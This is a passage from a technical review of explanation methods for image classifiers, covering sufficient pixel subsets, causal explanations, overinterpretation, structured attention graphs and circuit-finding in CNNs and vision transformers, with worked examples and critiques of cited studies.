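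## Pixel sets that are enough for the decision

A contrastive map can show what evidence favoured "cat" over "dog", but not how much of it the classifier needed to accept "cat". Some researchers therefore look for a sufficient subset, a small set of pixels that keeps the score at or above τ when the rest are masked. They argue that such a set explains the decision because the classifier would have made the same decision from those pixels alone.

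A pixel set that is enough for the decision is defined in terms of the threshold. Anyone who can run the classifier can check the set by masking the pixels outside it and reading one score. Unlike a heatmap, the set does not estimate how much each pixel contributed.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter and colleagues gave this view a precise form. Because an image may contain enough evidence several times over, they look for a collection of sets S₁, …, S_K that have no pixels in common. If f(S) is the class score when only the pixels in S are visible, the collection should meet three conditions:

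1. Every set is enough by itself, so f(Sₖ) ≥ τ for each k.
2. No set contains a smaller set that also reaches τ.
3. The pixels outside the collection are not enough, so f(R) < τ, where R is everything left over.

They describe the third condition as a form of completeness, but here the word means that masking the whole collection reverses the decision.

Even a small image has far too many subsets to test them all, so Carter and colleagues use a step-by-step search:

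1. Start with every pixel visible. Try masking each pixel in turn, then mask the one whose loss leaves the highest class score. Continue until no pixels are left, and record the order of removal.
2. From the fully masked image, restore the pixels in reverse order, beginning with the last one removed, until the score reaches τ. The restored pixels form a sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently. If the remaining pixels still give a score of at least τ, repeat the search among them. Otherwise stop.

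The removals continue even after the score falls below τ, because the score can rise again with fewer pixels. Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single pixel from a finished set takes the score below τ. This is slightly weaker than the second condition, since removing two pixels at once might still leave the score at or above τ.

The search works well on two examples that were a problem for heatmaps. It returns two sets, one for each eye, if either eye is enough for a full score, and one set containing both eyes if the classifier needs both. In the example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, it leaves A₃ out of every set, even though that feature has a large Shapley value.

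If the fully masked image already reaches τ, the search returns nothing. Carter and colleagues regard such a decision as a default that is hard to attribute to any part of the image.

The pixel subsets that were enough for a decision differed between two networks that recognised handwritten digits about equally well. For images of a 4, the convolutional network's subsets were mostly connected strokes covering a small part of the digit, while the subsets of a network with only fully connected layers were spread over the whole digit. A subset from one network was usually not enough for the other, so the two relied on different evidence.

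Nobody knows the correct subset of pixels for a digit, but biologists have catalogued the DNA patterns that proteins bind to, so subsets found for DNA can be checked against them. Carter and colleagues applied the search to 422 networks that predict whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. The subsets matched the catalogued patterns better than sets built from integrated gradients or from masking one position at a time.

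### A search that misses the whiskers

In the four-patch example, fur adds equally to both logits, so the cat probability is σ(2E + W − C). With τ = 0.7, the removals go as follows:

| Patch removed | Patches still visible | Cat probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | F, E, W, C | 0.881 |
| Collar | F, E, W | 0.953 |
| Fur | E, W | 0.953 |
| Whiskers | E | 0.881 |
| Ears | None | 0.5 |

The algorithm removes the collar first because the probability rises without it. It removes the ears last, and restoring them brings the probability back to 0.881, so the first sufficient subset is {E}. The algorithm then masks the ears and checks the fur, whiskers and collar together. They give a probability of 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the search stops and the collection contains only {E}.

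The whiskers alone give 0.731, which is also enough. The search misses them because the collar is still visible during the final check. The whiskers add 1 to the margin and the collar subtracts 1, so the margin is 0 and neither class is ahead. Another round of removals would have discarded the collar first and found {W}.

The three conditions don't determine a unique collection, because the collection {E} meets them and so does the collection of {E} and {W}. Carter and colleagues say that no further sufficient subset exists outside a collection. They also say that if the score is an increasing function of a weighted sum, every feature that is sufficient alone gets its own set. The four-patch classifier has this form, but the whiskers are a counterexample to both claims, since they are sufficient alone and the first collection omits them. The third condition guarantees only that the leftover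 pixels score below τ when all of them are visible together. A user who saw only {E} could wrongly conclude that nothing else in the image was enough for the classifier to accept it as a cat.

### What the hidden pixels might contain

A neutral stand-in is only one way to fill the rest of the image. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, use the term "sufficient reason" for a set of features that fixes the prediction, and they sort earlier methods by what those methods put in place of the other features:

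- A baseline sufficient reason preserves the decision when one fixed stand-in replaces the other pixels. Sufficient input subsets belong here.
- A probabilistic sufficient reason preserves it with a probability of at least 1 − δ when the other pixels have random contents from a chosen distribution.
- A robust sufficient reason preserves it whatever the other pixels contain, within a chosen range.

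Researchers who use formal logic call a minimal robust set an abductive explanation. Bassan and colleagues define the decision as the class with the highest score, but the same definitions work with a threshold. The next table applies these definitions to single patches at τ = 0.7. In the random case, each of the other patches is visible half the time. In the worst case, the other patches are set to the combination that gives the lowest cat score.

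| Patch kept | Probability with the others masked | Share of random cases accepted | Probability in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 0.881 | 100% | 0.731 |
| Whiskers | 0.731 | 75% | 0.5 |
| Fur | 0.5 | 62.5% | 0.269 |
| Collar | 0.269 | 50% | 0.269 |

The ears are sufficient in every sense. The whiskers are sufficient only against a blank background, because the classifier rejects the cat if the collar is visible and the ears are not. In this small case, the worst-case definition gives a principled reason to prefer {E} to {W}, a preference the search reached by accident.

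The guarantee depends on the range of contents allowed. Suppose the collar patch could also hold a larger collar that adds 2 to the dog logit. The ears would no longer be enough, and there would be two minimal sets, ears with whiskers and ears with the actual collar. The actual collar is evidence against the cat, but it is in the second set because fixing it rules out the larger collar. A reader could easily mistake the actual collar for evidence in the cat's favour.

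For photographs, the range is hard to choose. If the hidden pixels could contain anything, they could contain a large dog, and only a set covering much of the image would be sufficient. Many researchers therefore allow each hidden pixel to change only slightly from its actual value. But if the range is very narrow, no allowed change alters the decision, and even the empty set counts as sufficient.

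Finding the smallest sufficient set is hard under all three definitions. Bassan and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete with a fixed stand-in, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They also prove that finding the smallest robust or probabilistic reason belongs to classes of problems widely believed to be even harder. With a fixed stand-in, a single run of the network is enough to check a proposed set, but checking a robust reason means ruling out every permitted filling, which is itself a difficult problem.

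### Causes and explanations

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) takes its definition from a general theory of causation. An actual cause of a decision is a minimal group of pixel values that, if changed, would have changed the decision, if necessary with some other values held as they are. In the four-patch example, the ears are a cause, since masking them lowers the probability to 0.5. The whiskers are not a cause, because masking patches reverses the decision only if the ears are among them, and masking the ears alone is enough.

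Chockler and Halpern define an explanation relative to a set of situations that the user considers possible, which they call contexts. A group of pixel values explains a decision if it meets these requirements:

- Setting the pixels to these values produces the decision in every context.
- In every context where the values and the decision both occur, at least one of the values is part of an actual cause.
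- No smaller group does the same, and the values and the decision occur together in at least one context.

They also define partial explanations, which need to hold only with stated probabilities, and they extend the approach to decisions that something is absent.

One image can have several explanations. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a photograph of a cat might be explained by the ears and nose, by the tail and hind paws, or by the front paws and fur. They criticise an earlier definition that would accept only the combination of all three. Similarly, if a candidate needs one vote to win an election and has three potential supporters, any one supporter's vote explains a win under Chockler and Halpern's definition, while the earlier definition requires all three votes.

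*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) presents ReX, a tool built on this theory. ReX treats a pixel as a cause if there is some group of other pixels for which masking all or any part of the group leaves the label unchanged, but masking the whole group together with the pixel changes it. If either of two eyes is enough for the label, each eye is a cause, because masking it changes the label once the other is masked.

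ReX uses a ranking of the pixels to find a set for which the classifier still gives the original label when a masking colour replaces the other pixels. The set is always sufficient but may be larger than necessary. In the experiments, it covered about 5% of the image on average, less than the explanations from the other black-box tools tested. For one photograph of a ladybug, it covered 0.03%.

In ReX, an explanation is a minimal set of pixels that is sufficient when everything else has the masking colour. The ReX paper presents this as equivalent to the general definition when the contexts are all partial coverings of the image. In the four-patch example, however, the two definitions give different results for the whiskers. {W} is sufficient when all the other patches are masked, but not when the ears are masked and the collar is visible. The definitions would agree if uncovering more of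 an image could never reverse the decision, but this isn't guaranteed for real classifiers, as the example of the ladybug and the eft showed.

ReX also assumes that pixels are causally independent. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues concede that this may seem far-fetched, since a cat's eye usually lies below its ear. They reply that covering the ear in a photograph does not change the pixels of the eye, and that an image of a partly covered cat is still valid. This is a good defence of masking parts of an image, but it does not show that the classifier has learned to treat the eye and ear separately. Chockler and Halpern are more cautious, and suggest that good explanations will have to account for causal connections between pixels.

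*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) tests how much such connections can matter, using tables of yes-or-no features instead of images and a causal model that specifies how some features determine others. In one example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, above a threshold of 0.5. The example shows that a list of what is enough for a decision is different from a list of what would reverse it. The minimal sufficient set is high expenses and negative cash flow together, but each is also an actual cause, so changing either one can bring the score below the threshold. For cash flow, this works only if another feature stays at its actual value.

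Strobel and colleagues also explained the outputs of a network that selects households in a US food-assistance programme for error reviews. When they treated the inputs as independent, the median number of causes per household rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to their causal model. They built that model from the programme's regulations, but no comparable rules exist for photographs. Their method finds every minimal cause, but it reliably handled only up to 28 variables within a three-minute limit.

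### Overinterpretation

A sufficient subset of a photograph can contain nothing that people recognize. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the search to three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They set τ at 0.99 and used only images that the networks had classified with at least that confidence. The average subset covered between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or about 22 to 26 scattered pixels. The researchers use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier assigns a class with high confidence based on pixels that make no sense to people.

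They confirmed the last part with a small test in which four people tried to classify 100 of the photographs with only some of the pixels visible. The participants were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% visible and 68.2% with half visible. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and people classify about 94% of the complete photographs correctly.

The study also covered ImageNet, where removing one pixel at a time would take around four billion runs of the network for each subset. Carter and colleagues therefore used the gradient to choose which pixels to remove, 100 at a time. On average, 9.1% of the image was enough for an Inception network to reach a confidence of 0.9. For a pizza, the subset followed the edge of the plate and the table behind it, and for a traffic light it consisted of sky.

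Carter and colleagues tested whether such small subsets reach the 99% threshold because the networks are overconfident. They recalibrated the three CIFAR-10 networks so that their probabilities better matched their accuracy. For the two ResNets, the average subsets grew only to 2.9% and 3.5% of the image. For VGG-16, they grew to 8.3%, but only 23 test images still reached the threshold.

### The network or the masking

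The researchers believe that the subsets contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. To show this, they used a trained network to choose the most important 5% of pixels in every training and test photograph, set the rest to zero and trained new networks on the result. The new networks were almost as accurate on the masked test photographs as ordinary networks are on complete ones:

| Network that chose the pixels | Its usual accuracy on full images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG-16 |
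|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

New networks trained on a random 5% of pixels reached only 50% to 54% accuracy. Carter and colleagues conclude that the chosen pixels carry valid signals that generalise to new images.

This argument has a problem, because the network that chose the pixels had seen the complete test photograph and kept the pixels that best supported its own answer. The choice of pixels could therefore reveal that answer, even if the pixels themselves contained little evidence. The table is consistent with this, since accuracy depends much more on which network chose the pixels than on which network learned from them. A ResNet20 that saw only the 5% of pixels chosen by a ResNet18 scored 94.9%, higher than a ResNet20 trained on complete photographs.

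As a precaution, Carter and colleagues ran the search for the predicted class instead of the correct one, so that the selection could not add the right label to a misclassified photograph. But the networks classified more than 90% of the photographs correctly, and for those the predicted class is the correct class.

Their test of transfer between networks supports the same conclusion. A ResNet18 classified the 5% subsets chosen using its own scores with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, accuracy was 25.8% for another ResNet18 trained on the same data from a different random start, 29.2% for a ResNet20 and 27.5% for a VGG-16. The researchers infer that many different patterns in the data are good enough for accurate classification, and that each network learns its own. But the search tries about half a million masked versions of each photograph and keeps the ones that score highest, so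 it could easily find combinations of pixels that exploit one network's odd responses to nearly empty images.

Masking matters here because the original networks had never trained on images that were 95% blank. When Carter and colleagues gave full photographs to the networks trained on the chosen pixels, accuracy fell to between 21% and 42%. They attribute the drop to full photographs being too different from the images these networks learned from. Sparse images could also be too different from the ones the original networks learned from. On ImageNet, a random 10% of the pixels still held much of the information, but an ordinary Inception network could not use it. Its accuracy on these images was about 0.75%, while an Inception network trained on such images reached 64.5%.

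Some of the patterns also came from the algorithm. The subsets for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom edge of the image, which looked as if the network relied on the background. When the researchers broke ties between equally unimportant pixels at random, the cluster moved to the centre.

Masking does not explain all of the study's results. At every threshold tested, misclassified photographs had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them and lower confidence normally requires more pixels. Subset size therefore reflects something about how the network processes the complete photograph. The 99% confidence is also a real fault, since a good classifier would have low confidence when given only 25 scattered pixels. There is much weaker evidence that the network based its decision about the complete photograph on those same pixels.

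### Networks trained to give sufficient reasons

If unfamiliar masked images are the problem, one remedy is to train the network on them. Carter and colleagues tried a simple version, setting a random fifth of the pixels to zero during both training and testing, and the sufficient subsets grew. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary test images and rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones. The researchers suggest that dropping pixels disrupts misleading patterns. But it also makes masked images familiar to the network, so the larger subsets are consistent with either explanation of the original result.

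Bassan and colleagues object that random masking may hide essential features and gives no guidance on how many to hide. Their networks learn which pixels to keep. Each network outputs the usual class scores and an explanation mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every input feature. The features whose mask value is at least τ form the proposed sufficient reason. This τ is comparable to a heatmap cut-off and does not determine which class the network accepts.

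During training, every image passes through the network twice. The first pass produces a prediction and a mask. For the second pass, the procedure keeps the selected pixels and replaces the others. Training then minimises

L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card.

The first term rewards predicting the correct label for the full image. The second rewards predicting the same label for the masked image as for the full one. The third is the sum of the mask values, which keeps the set small. Without it, the network could select every pixel. The weights λ and ξ control the balance between the three terms.

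Depending on the kind of sufficiency wanted, the replacement pixels can be a fixed baseline, a random sample, or the output of an adversarial attack, which searches for small changes to the unselected pixels that would alter the prediction. Bassan and colleagues report that the selected sets are small and faithful, that producing them takes much less time than searching for them afterwards, and that the networks predict about as well as ordinary ones.

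The training encourages sufficiency but does not guarantee it for a new image, so a user still has to mask the other pixels and check. Because the same network selects the pixels and then classifies them, it could learn to encode the class in the positions it selects. The loss does not prevent this, and the problem resembles the one with retraining on chosen pixels. As with a B-cos network, its explanations apply only to its own decisions.

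## Graphs of how class confidence depends on regions and neurons

A list of sufficient subsets gives sets of pixels that are each enough for the decision, but it does not show how far the class score falls when part of a set is missing. Some researchers therefore draw a graph in which each node is a set of image regions, labelled with its class score, and each edge connects two sets that differ by one region. Others draw graphs whose nodes are units inside the network, to trace how evidence reaches the class score.

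### What one heatmap leaves out

Suppose one classifier accepts a class if either of two patches in an image, A and B, is visible, and another accepts it only if both are.

| Patches visible | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Shapley values give each patch 0.5 for both classifiers, so their heatmaps are identical even though the classifiers behave differently when one patch is hidden. Occlusion distinguishes the classifiers, but when either patch is enough, it gives both patches 0, as it did with the two eyes. All heatmaps have this limitation, because an image with n patches has 2ⁿ possible scores, one for each combination of visible patches, and a heatmap has only n numbers.

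Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) make this argument in *One Explanation is Not Enough* with a photograph of a goldfinch. A VGG network could predict "goldfinch" with high confidence from any one of three different parts of the bird, but neither of two ordinary heatmaps made this apparent. They propose describing such a decision as a logical statement, in which the network accepts the class if it sees all the patches of one region, or all the patches of another, and so on.

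### Structured attention graphs

Their structured attention graph displays this statement together with the scores of incomplete regions. They build it in four steps:

1. Divide the image into a 7 by 7 grid of 49 patches. To test a set of patches, mask the others with black or a heavy blur and run the network. The masks have slightly rounded edges, because the network could mistake sharp corners for features.
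2. Search for minimal regions. These are sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the full image's probability for the target class and contain no smaller set that does.
3. Choose three of these regions that overlap as little as possible. They become the roots of the graph.
4. Delete one patch at a time from each root. Each remaining set becomes a child node with its own probability. Repeat this for the children, but do not expand a node whose probability is below 40%.

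An edge therefore represents removing one patch, and the difference between its two nodes' scores is the effect of removing it. In the two-patch example, the graph for "either is enough" has two roots, A and B. The graph for "both are needed" has one root containing both patches, and its two children each have a score of 0.

One of the researchers' graphs shows why VGG labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart". A fence along the coast and its reflection both looked like the side of a cart. The probability of "shopping cart" was 52% with only the fence visible and over 83% with both visible, but the reflection was not enough by itself.

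The 49 patches have about 563 trillion subsets, too many for the second step to test them all. Shitole and colleagues instead use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising sets (the beam width) and extends them one patch at a time. With a width of 15, the search starts from the 15 patches with the highest values in a heatmap. In each round, it extends each set by each of the 15 highest-valued patches that the set lacks, runs the network on the 225 results and keeps the best 15. A region of ten patches takes nine rounds, or about 2,000 runs of the network.

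Because the search builds larger sets from smaller ones, it may test a set of three patches without having tested every pair inside it. A region can then include an unnecessary patch. The fourth step would reveal this, because deleting that patch would leave a child that still meets the 90% requirement.

This requirement is also relative to the full image's probability. If the full image has a probability of 0.75, a region needs only 0.675. At a decision threshold of τ = 0.7, a region scoring 0.68 would count as enough in the graph, but the user would reject an image showing only that region.

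### How often a small region is enough

Shitole and colleagues ran the search on the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set. For about 80% of them, VGG had a minimal region of at most 10 of the 49 patches, or about 20% of the image. When they instead selected patches by their values on a heatmap from either Grad-CAM or I-GOS (which uses integrated gradients to optimise a mask), they found such a region for only about 50% of the images. The search had an advantage because it tried many combinations against the same requirement that defined success. The result still shows that the highest-ranked patches on a heatmap are often not the smallest combination that the network needs.

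These experiments used black masks. With blurred masks, small regions were enough for more of the images, and the researchers suggest that the edges of black areas disturb the network.

The evidence that images usually have several alternatives is weaker. With the widest beam, Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 regions per image when regions share no patches, and 4.51 when two regions may share one patch. They also report that the most common number of non-overlapping regions is two. But their breakdown of the same search shows only one such region in 79% of images, two in 15%, three in 2% and four in 1%. Those percentages imply an average of about 1.2 and make one by far the most common number, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right. If the breakdown is correct, only a sizeable minority of images have completely separate alternatives.

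The counts also depend on how wide the search is. With a beam width of 3, the search found 1.72 non-overlapping regions per image instead of 1.87. For a ResNet-50, the search with the widest beam found 1.73, or 3.41 when regions could share one patch. Each count is a lower limit on the number of alternatives, because a wider search may find more.

### Predicting the network with a graph

Shitole and colleagues then tested whether the graphs help people predict what the network will do. Sixty engineering students in three groups each worked through ten photographs. They saw two copies of each photograph with different parts hidden, and predicted which copy would lead the network to give the original label a higher probability. They answered once without an explanation and once with a structured attention graph, a Grad-CAM map or an I-GOS map, depending on their group. Students with a graph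 could click on a copy to highlight the nodes that shared patches with it.

Students with graphs chose correctly 8.6 times out of 10 on average, compared with 5.4 for those with I-GOS heatmaps and 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Guessing would give 5. The graph group was also more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, while the heatmap groups were about equally confident in both.

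The difference is impressively large, but the task suited the graphs. The students had to compare two partly hidden versions of the photograph, and the graphs gave the network's scores for similar versions, though not for those two. A heatmap gives no such scores. The study therefore shows that people can read this kind of dependence from a graph, but not whether graphs would make them better at noticing a wrong label or predicting the network's behaviour on a new photograph.

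Another 40 students used reduced versions. One group had the graph but couldn't click on it, and the other could click but saw only the three roots. Both groups did significantly worse than the students with the full version. The roots alone amount to a short list of sufficient regions, so the result suggests that seeing the scores of incomplete regions also helps people. Students who had the graph without clicking still did significantly better than those with heatmaps.

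Readers took longer to read the full graph than a heatmap, and longer still without the clicking. The graph also takes longer to produce. On one graphics processor, finding the regions with the widest beam took 28 seconds per image and the finished graph took 38, while a Grad-CAM map took under 4. A beam width of 3 reduced the total to 20 seconds.

### Networks that add up partial evidence

"Either" and "both" are the two extremes, but a network may also lose confidence gradually as patches disappear. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used the same search to measure how common each pattern is in 13 networks. They searched 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a beam width of 5 and blurred masks. They then removed patches from each minimal region and counted the partial sets that kept at least half of the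 full image's probability.

| Network | Minimal regions per image | Patches per region | Partial sets keeping at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

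Each image has more regions here than in the earlier study because these regions may overlap freely. Jiang and colleagues call a network disjunctive if it can reach a confident prediction from any of several small regions, and compositional if many parts contribute and losing one only weakens the prediction. The older convolutional networks lose confidence quickly once a region is incomplete, while ConvNeXt and the ordinary transformers keep much more of theirs.

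The number of partial sets depends partly on region size, since a region of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets and a region of six has only 62. Another experiment compared versions of ConvNeXt with similar region sizes but different ways of normalising activations, that is, rescaling them between layers. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation reduced the number of partial sets from 3,090 to 673, while the number of regions stayed at 9.3 and their size at about 6.5 patches. A similar change to Swin reduced the number from 4,276 to 943. The researchers suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong channels dominate because it rescales each channel separately.

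A heatmap, with one number per patch, summarises a network fairly well if the network's score falls gradually and roughly in proportion as patches are removed. The case for a graph is stronger where the score drops suddenly or another region can make up for the missing one. Jiang and colleagues stress that these patterns are averages, and that any of the networks may behave either way on a particular image.

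### Choosing units inside the network

Graphs over regions require only the network's outputs. They show that the fence and its reflection together support "shopping cart", but not how the network combines them. To trace that, researchers need graphs whose nodes are units inside the network, and they must choose which of the thousands of units to include.

How strongly a unit activates is a poor guide to its importance for a class. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) measures a unit's influence as the gradient of the class score with respect to that unit, averaged over many images of the class. The researchers kept the most influential units in one layer of VGG-16, set the rest to zero and used the reduced network to recognise a single class. For chainsaws, the share of images recognised rose from 14% with the full network to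 71%. Choosing units by average activation gave 21% at best. As few as 1% of the layer's units could match the full network when chosen by influence, compared with at least half when chosen by activation.

These reduced networks show which units are enough to recognise a class, but not how units in different layers depend on one another. A graph also needs edges to represent those dependencies.

### Inference graphs

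*Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* (Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues, 2021) connects patterns of activity across layers. At each position in a convolutional layer, the channels form a list of activations. The method groups similar lists into clusters, called visual words. One cluster might correspond to green diagonal lines and another to the leafy top of a pineapple.

The edges come from counting. For each upper-layer word s and lower-layer word t, the method counts how often t occurs inside the receptive field of s. This gives a transition probability, P(t | s), the proportion of positions beneath s at which t occurs. Starting from the class output, the method gives every word in the layer below a score:

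score(t) = Σₛ n(s, t) × log [P(t | s) / P(t)].

The sum runs over the words already selected in the layer above. P(t) is how common t is in general, and n(s, t) is the number of times s and t occur together in the images to be explained. Suppose t fills 20% of the positions beneath s but 5% of positions overall. The ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is 1.39, so ten joint occurrences add 13.9 to the score. The method keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring words and repeats the process one layer down. The published graphs show three words per layer.

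For the class "pineapple" in VGG-16, the top words were a grassy head, the fruit's body and a rough texture with a rounded edge. Lower in the graph, the grassy head led to vegetation and then to green textures and diagonal lines. Konforti and colleagues also made a graph for one pineapple photograph that VGG-16 had labelled "swing". Its top words were a vertical rope shape, sand and foliage. The rope shape led back to isolated vertical lines.

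This explanation of the mistake is plausible, but the edges record co-occurrence. Swings often hang over sand and grass, so the words for sand and grass would score highly in photographs labelled "swing" even if the network ignored them. The words do carry information about the class. In a small ResNet, a classifier given only the word counts from the last convolutional layer came close to the network's own error rate of 8.8%. This shows that the words can predict the class, but the network may have used other information. A direct test would be to remove the vertical lines and see whether the "swing" score fell.

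The graphs also depend on the other images in the analysis. Konforti and colleagues could not fit enough words for all of ImageNet into memory, so they built a separate set of words for each class from images of that class and of the classes it is confused with. A different choice of these classes would change P(t), and so could change the words in the graph. They named the words by looking at example patches, so a label such as "vertical rope shape" is an interpretation.

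### Graphs from cutting connections

Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, base their graphs on interventions. They start at the output for one class and work backwards:

1. In the last hidden layer, set the weight between one neuron and the class output to zero, and record how the class logit changes for many images of that class.
2. Apply a t-test at the 0.05 level. If cutting the connection significantly lowers the logit, the neuron is critical. If it significantly raises the logit, the neuron is harmful to the class. Leave out the others.
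3. Move down one layer. For each neuron there, cut all its connections to the critical neurons above at the same time, and apply the same test. Continue towards the input.

In convolutional layers, the nodes are channels and the connections are filters. An edge in this graph, unlike one in an inference graph, has a causal meaning because the researchers changed the connection and measured the result.

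They repeated the procedure 1,000 times on four networks, weakening the connections by varying amounts instead of cutting them, and 98% to 100% of the nodes appeared in every run. They then masked the critical neurons, starting with those that had the largest effects. Accuracy on the class fell sharply before they had masked 20% of these neurons. Even masking half of them removed at most 3.8% of a network's neurons on average. Some loss was expected because they had chosen the neurons for their effect on that class, but the decline shows that the effects persist when many neurons are masked together.

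The significance test is a weak way to decide what belongs in the graph. If none of the 512 neurons in a layer had any average effect, a test at the 0.05 level would still select about 26 of them by chance, and the procedure does not correct for this. With enough images, the test would also select neurons whose effects are real but tiny.

Testing one neuron at a time has the same weakness as occlusion. If either of two neurons is enough to support the class, neither will appear in the graph.

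Some graphs with "causal" in their name involve no interventions. Azam, Sanjeewani and colleagues present a "Causal Relational Attribution Graph" in *Unified graph-based framework for visual explainability in convolutional neural networks*. Its nodes are the four quarters of the image. To weight an edge, their algorithm multiplies the Grad-CAM values of two quarters position by position and takes the average, does the same with integrated gradients, and adds the two results. Two quarters with high values therefore get a strong edge whether the network needs both or only one of them. The weights add no information to the two heatmaps, and multiplication gives the same result in either order, so the edges cannot show which quarter influences the other. The researchers report good results on many standard heatmap measures, but those measures do not test whether the edges are right. They plan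 to study how people read the graphs.

### Class circuits in vision transformers

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) intervene on the connections, or edges, in vision transformers to find a circuit, a small set of edges that is enough to recognise a class. Each attention head and each small fully connected block in a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later components read. An edge is the contribution of one component to the input of a later one.

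The method uses 128 correctly classified photographs of the class, each paired with a copy in which an in-fill replaces the object. It tests the edges one by one, replacing the component's contribution along each edge with its contribution when processing the copy. If this barely changes a measure based on the target class's logit, the method leaves the edge out of the circuit and keeps the substitution in place while testing the next edge. The method therefore masks connections instead of pixels, using the copy without the object as the baseline.

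In a transformer trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges recognised their classes almost perfectly. The best of the faster methods, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. Circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many edges with each other but few with the circuit for "revolver".

The accuracy figures come from photographs of the target class, so they show that the circuit still recognizes the class but give little evidence about false alarms. A circuit that labelled every image "corgi" would also score perfectly. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by combining the circuits of two classes and using them to tell the classes apart without more training. High accuracy also does not guarantee that the circuit preserves the probability. If the class stays in first place but its probability falls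 from 0.9 to 0.6, the accuracy is unchanged, but a user with τ = 0.7 would make the opposite decision.

Each photograph and its baseline copy share the same background, so edges that carry only background evidence change very little and drop out of the circuit. The researchers intended this because they wanted circuits for objects, but such a circuit would be a poor tool for discovering that a network recognises waterbirds by the water behind them.

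When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for one class with different photographs, the circuits overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8, measured as the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit. Two circuits of 100 edges with an overlap of 0.6 share 75 edges. They attribute the differences to alternative routes inside the network. This fits how the search works, because once it removes one of two interchangeable edges, the other becomes necessary and stays, so the circuit contains only one of them. They suggest treating the result as one of many possible circuits. Differences between the samples of photographs could also explain part of the variation.

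The strongest evidence that such circuits affect the output comes from a network that matches images with text. Writing a misleading word on a photograph can make this network name the word instead of the object. The researchers found the circuits that carried this effect and suppressed the activity associated with the word there. For large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not produce this pattern. For text in a frame around the picture, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell more, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

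### What pruning removes

Each of these graphs shows a small part of a much larger one. The three roots of a structured attention graph are the minimal regions that overlap least, which may not be the most typical. For example, if 13 of 15 minimal regions contained a bird's head, the graph could include the two that don't, and a reader might underestimate the head's importance. A region missing from the graph may also be sufficient. Shitole and colleagues assume that uncovering more of an image never lowers the score, but the ladybug that became an eft is a counterexample. The claim that either region is enough therefore holds only when everything else is masked.

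Graphs inside the network need far more pruning. Żukowska and colleagues made the search practical by treating all the attention heads in a layer as a single receiver, which divides the number of edges by roughly the number of heads. The method must still test each remaining edge at least once, so they leave the largest transformers to future work.

Two other papers from 2026 use finer units, called features, which a separately trained network extracts from the activations. Neither studies an image classifier. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* studies a model that answers prompts about images. For each prompt, the paper's method fixes the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at their actual values, so that the features' contributions add up linearly. It then deletes edges below a cut-off, and human experts work out the final circuit. Because the attention patterns are fixed,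 the graph can show what information passed between positions but not why the model attended to them.

*DifFRACT* (2026) traces features in a model that generates images. Its graphs have about 10,000 nodes before simplification, because a feature counts as a separate node at each position. Merging each feature's positions leaves about 900 to 1,000 nodes and at least 270,000 edges. Merging preserves the total contribution but can hide cancellations. If a feature adds 3 to the target at one position and subtracts 3 at another, the merged edge is 0, and the feature looks irrelevant.

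Deleting weak edges carries a similar risk, because a thousand contributions of 0.001 add up to 1. *DifFRACT* reduces this risk by using separate error nodes to collect most of the contributions from features it does not expand, so a reader can see how much of the total the displayed features do not explain.

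## How the explanation changes when the threshold moves

Two users can run the same classifier on the same image and reach opposite decisions because they chose different values of the threshold τ. Their explanations can differ only if the explanation method uses τ in its calculation, and most heatmap methods do not.

Gradient maps, class activation maps, relevance maps and masking maps all start from the class score and do not use τ. So for a fixed image and target class, the map is the same at every threshold, as it was for the cat logit in the four-patch example.

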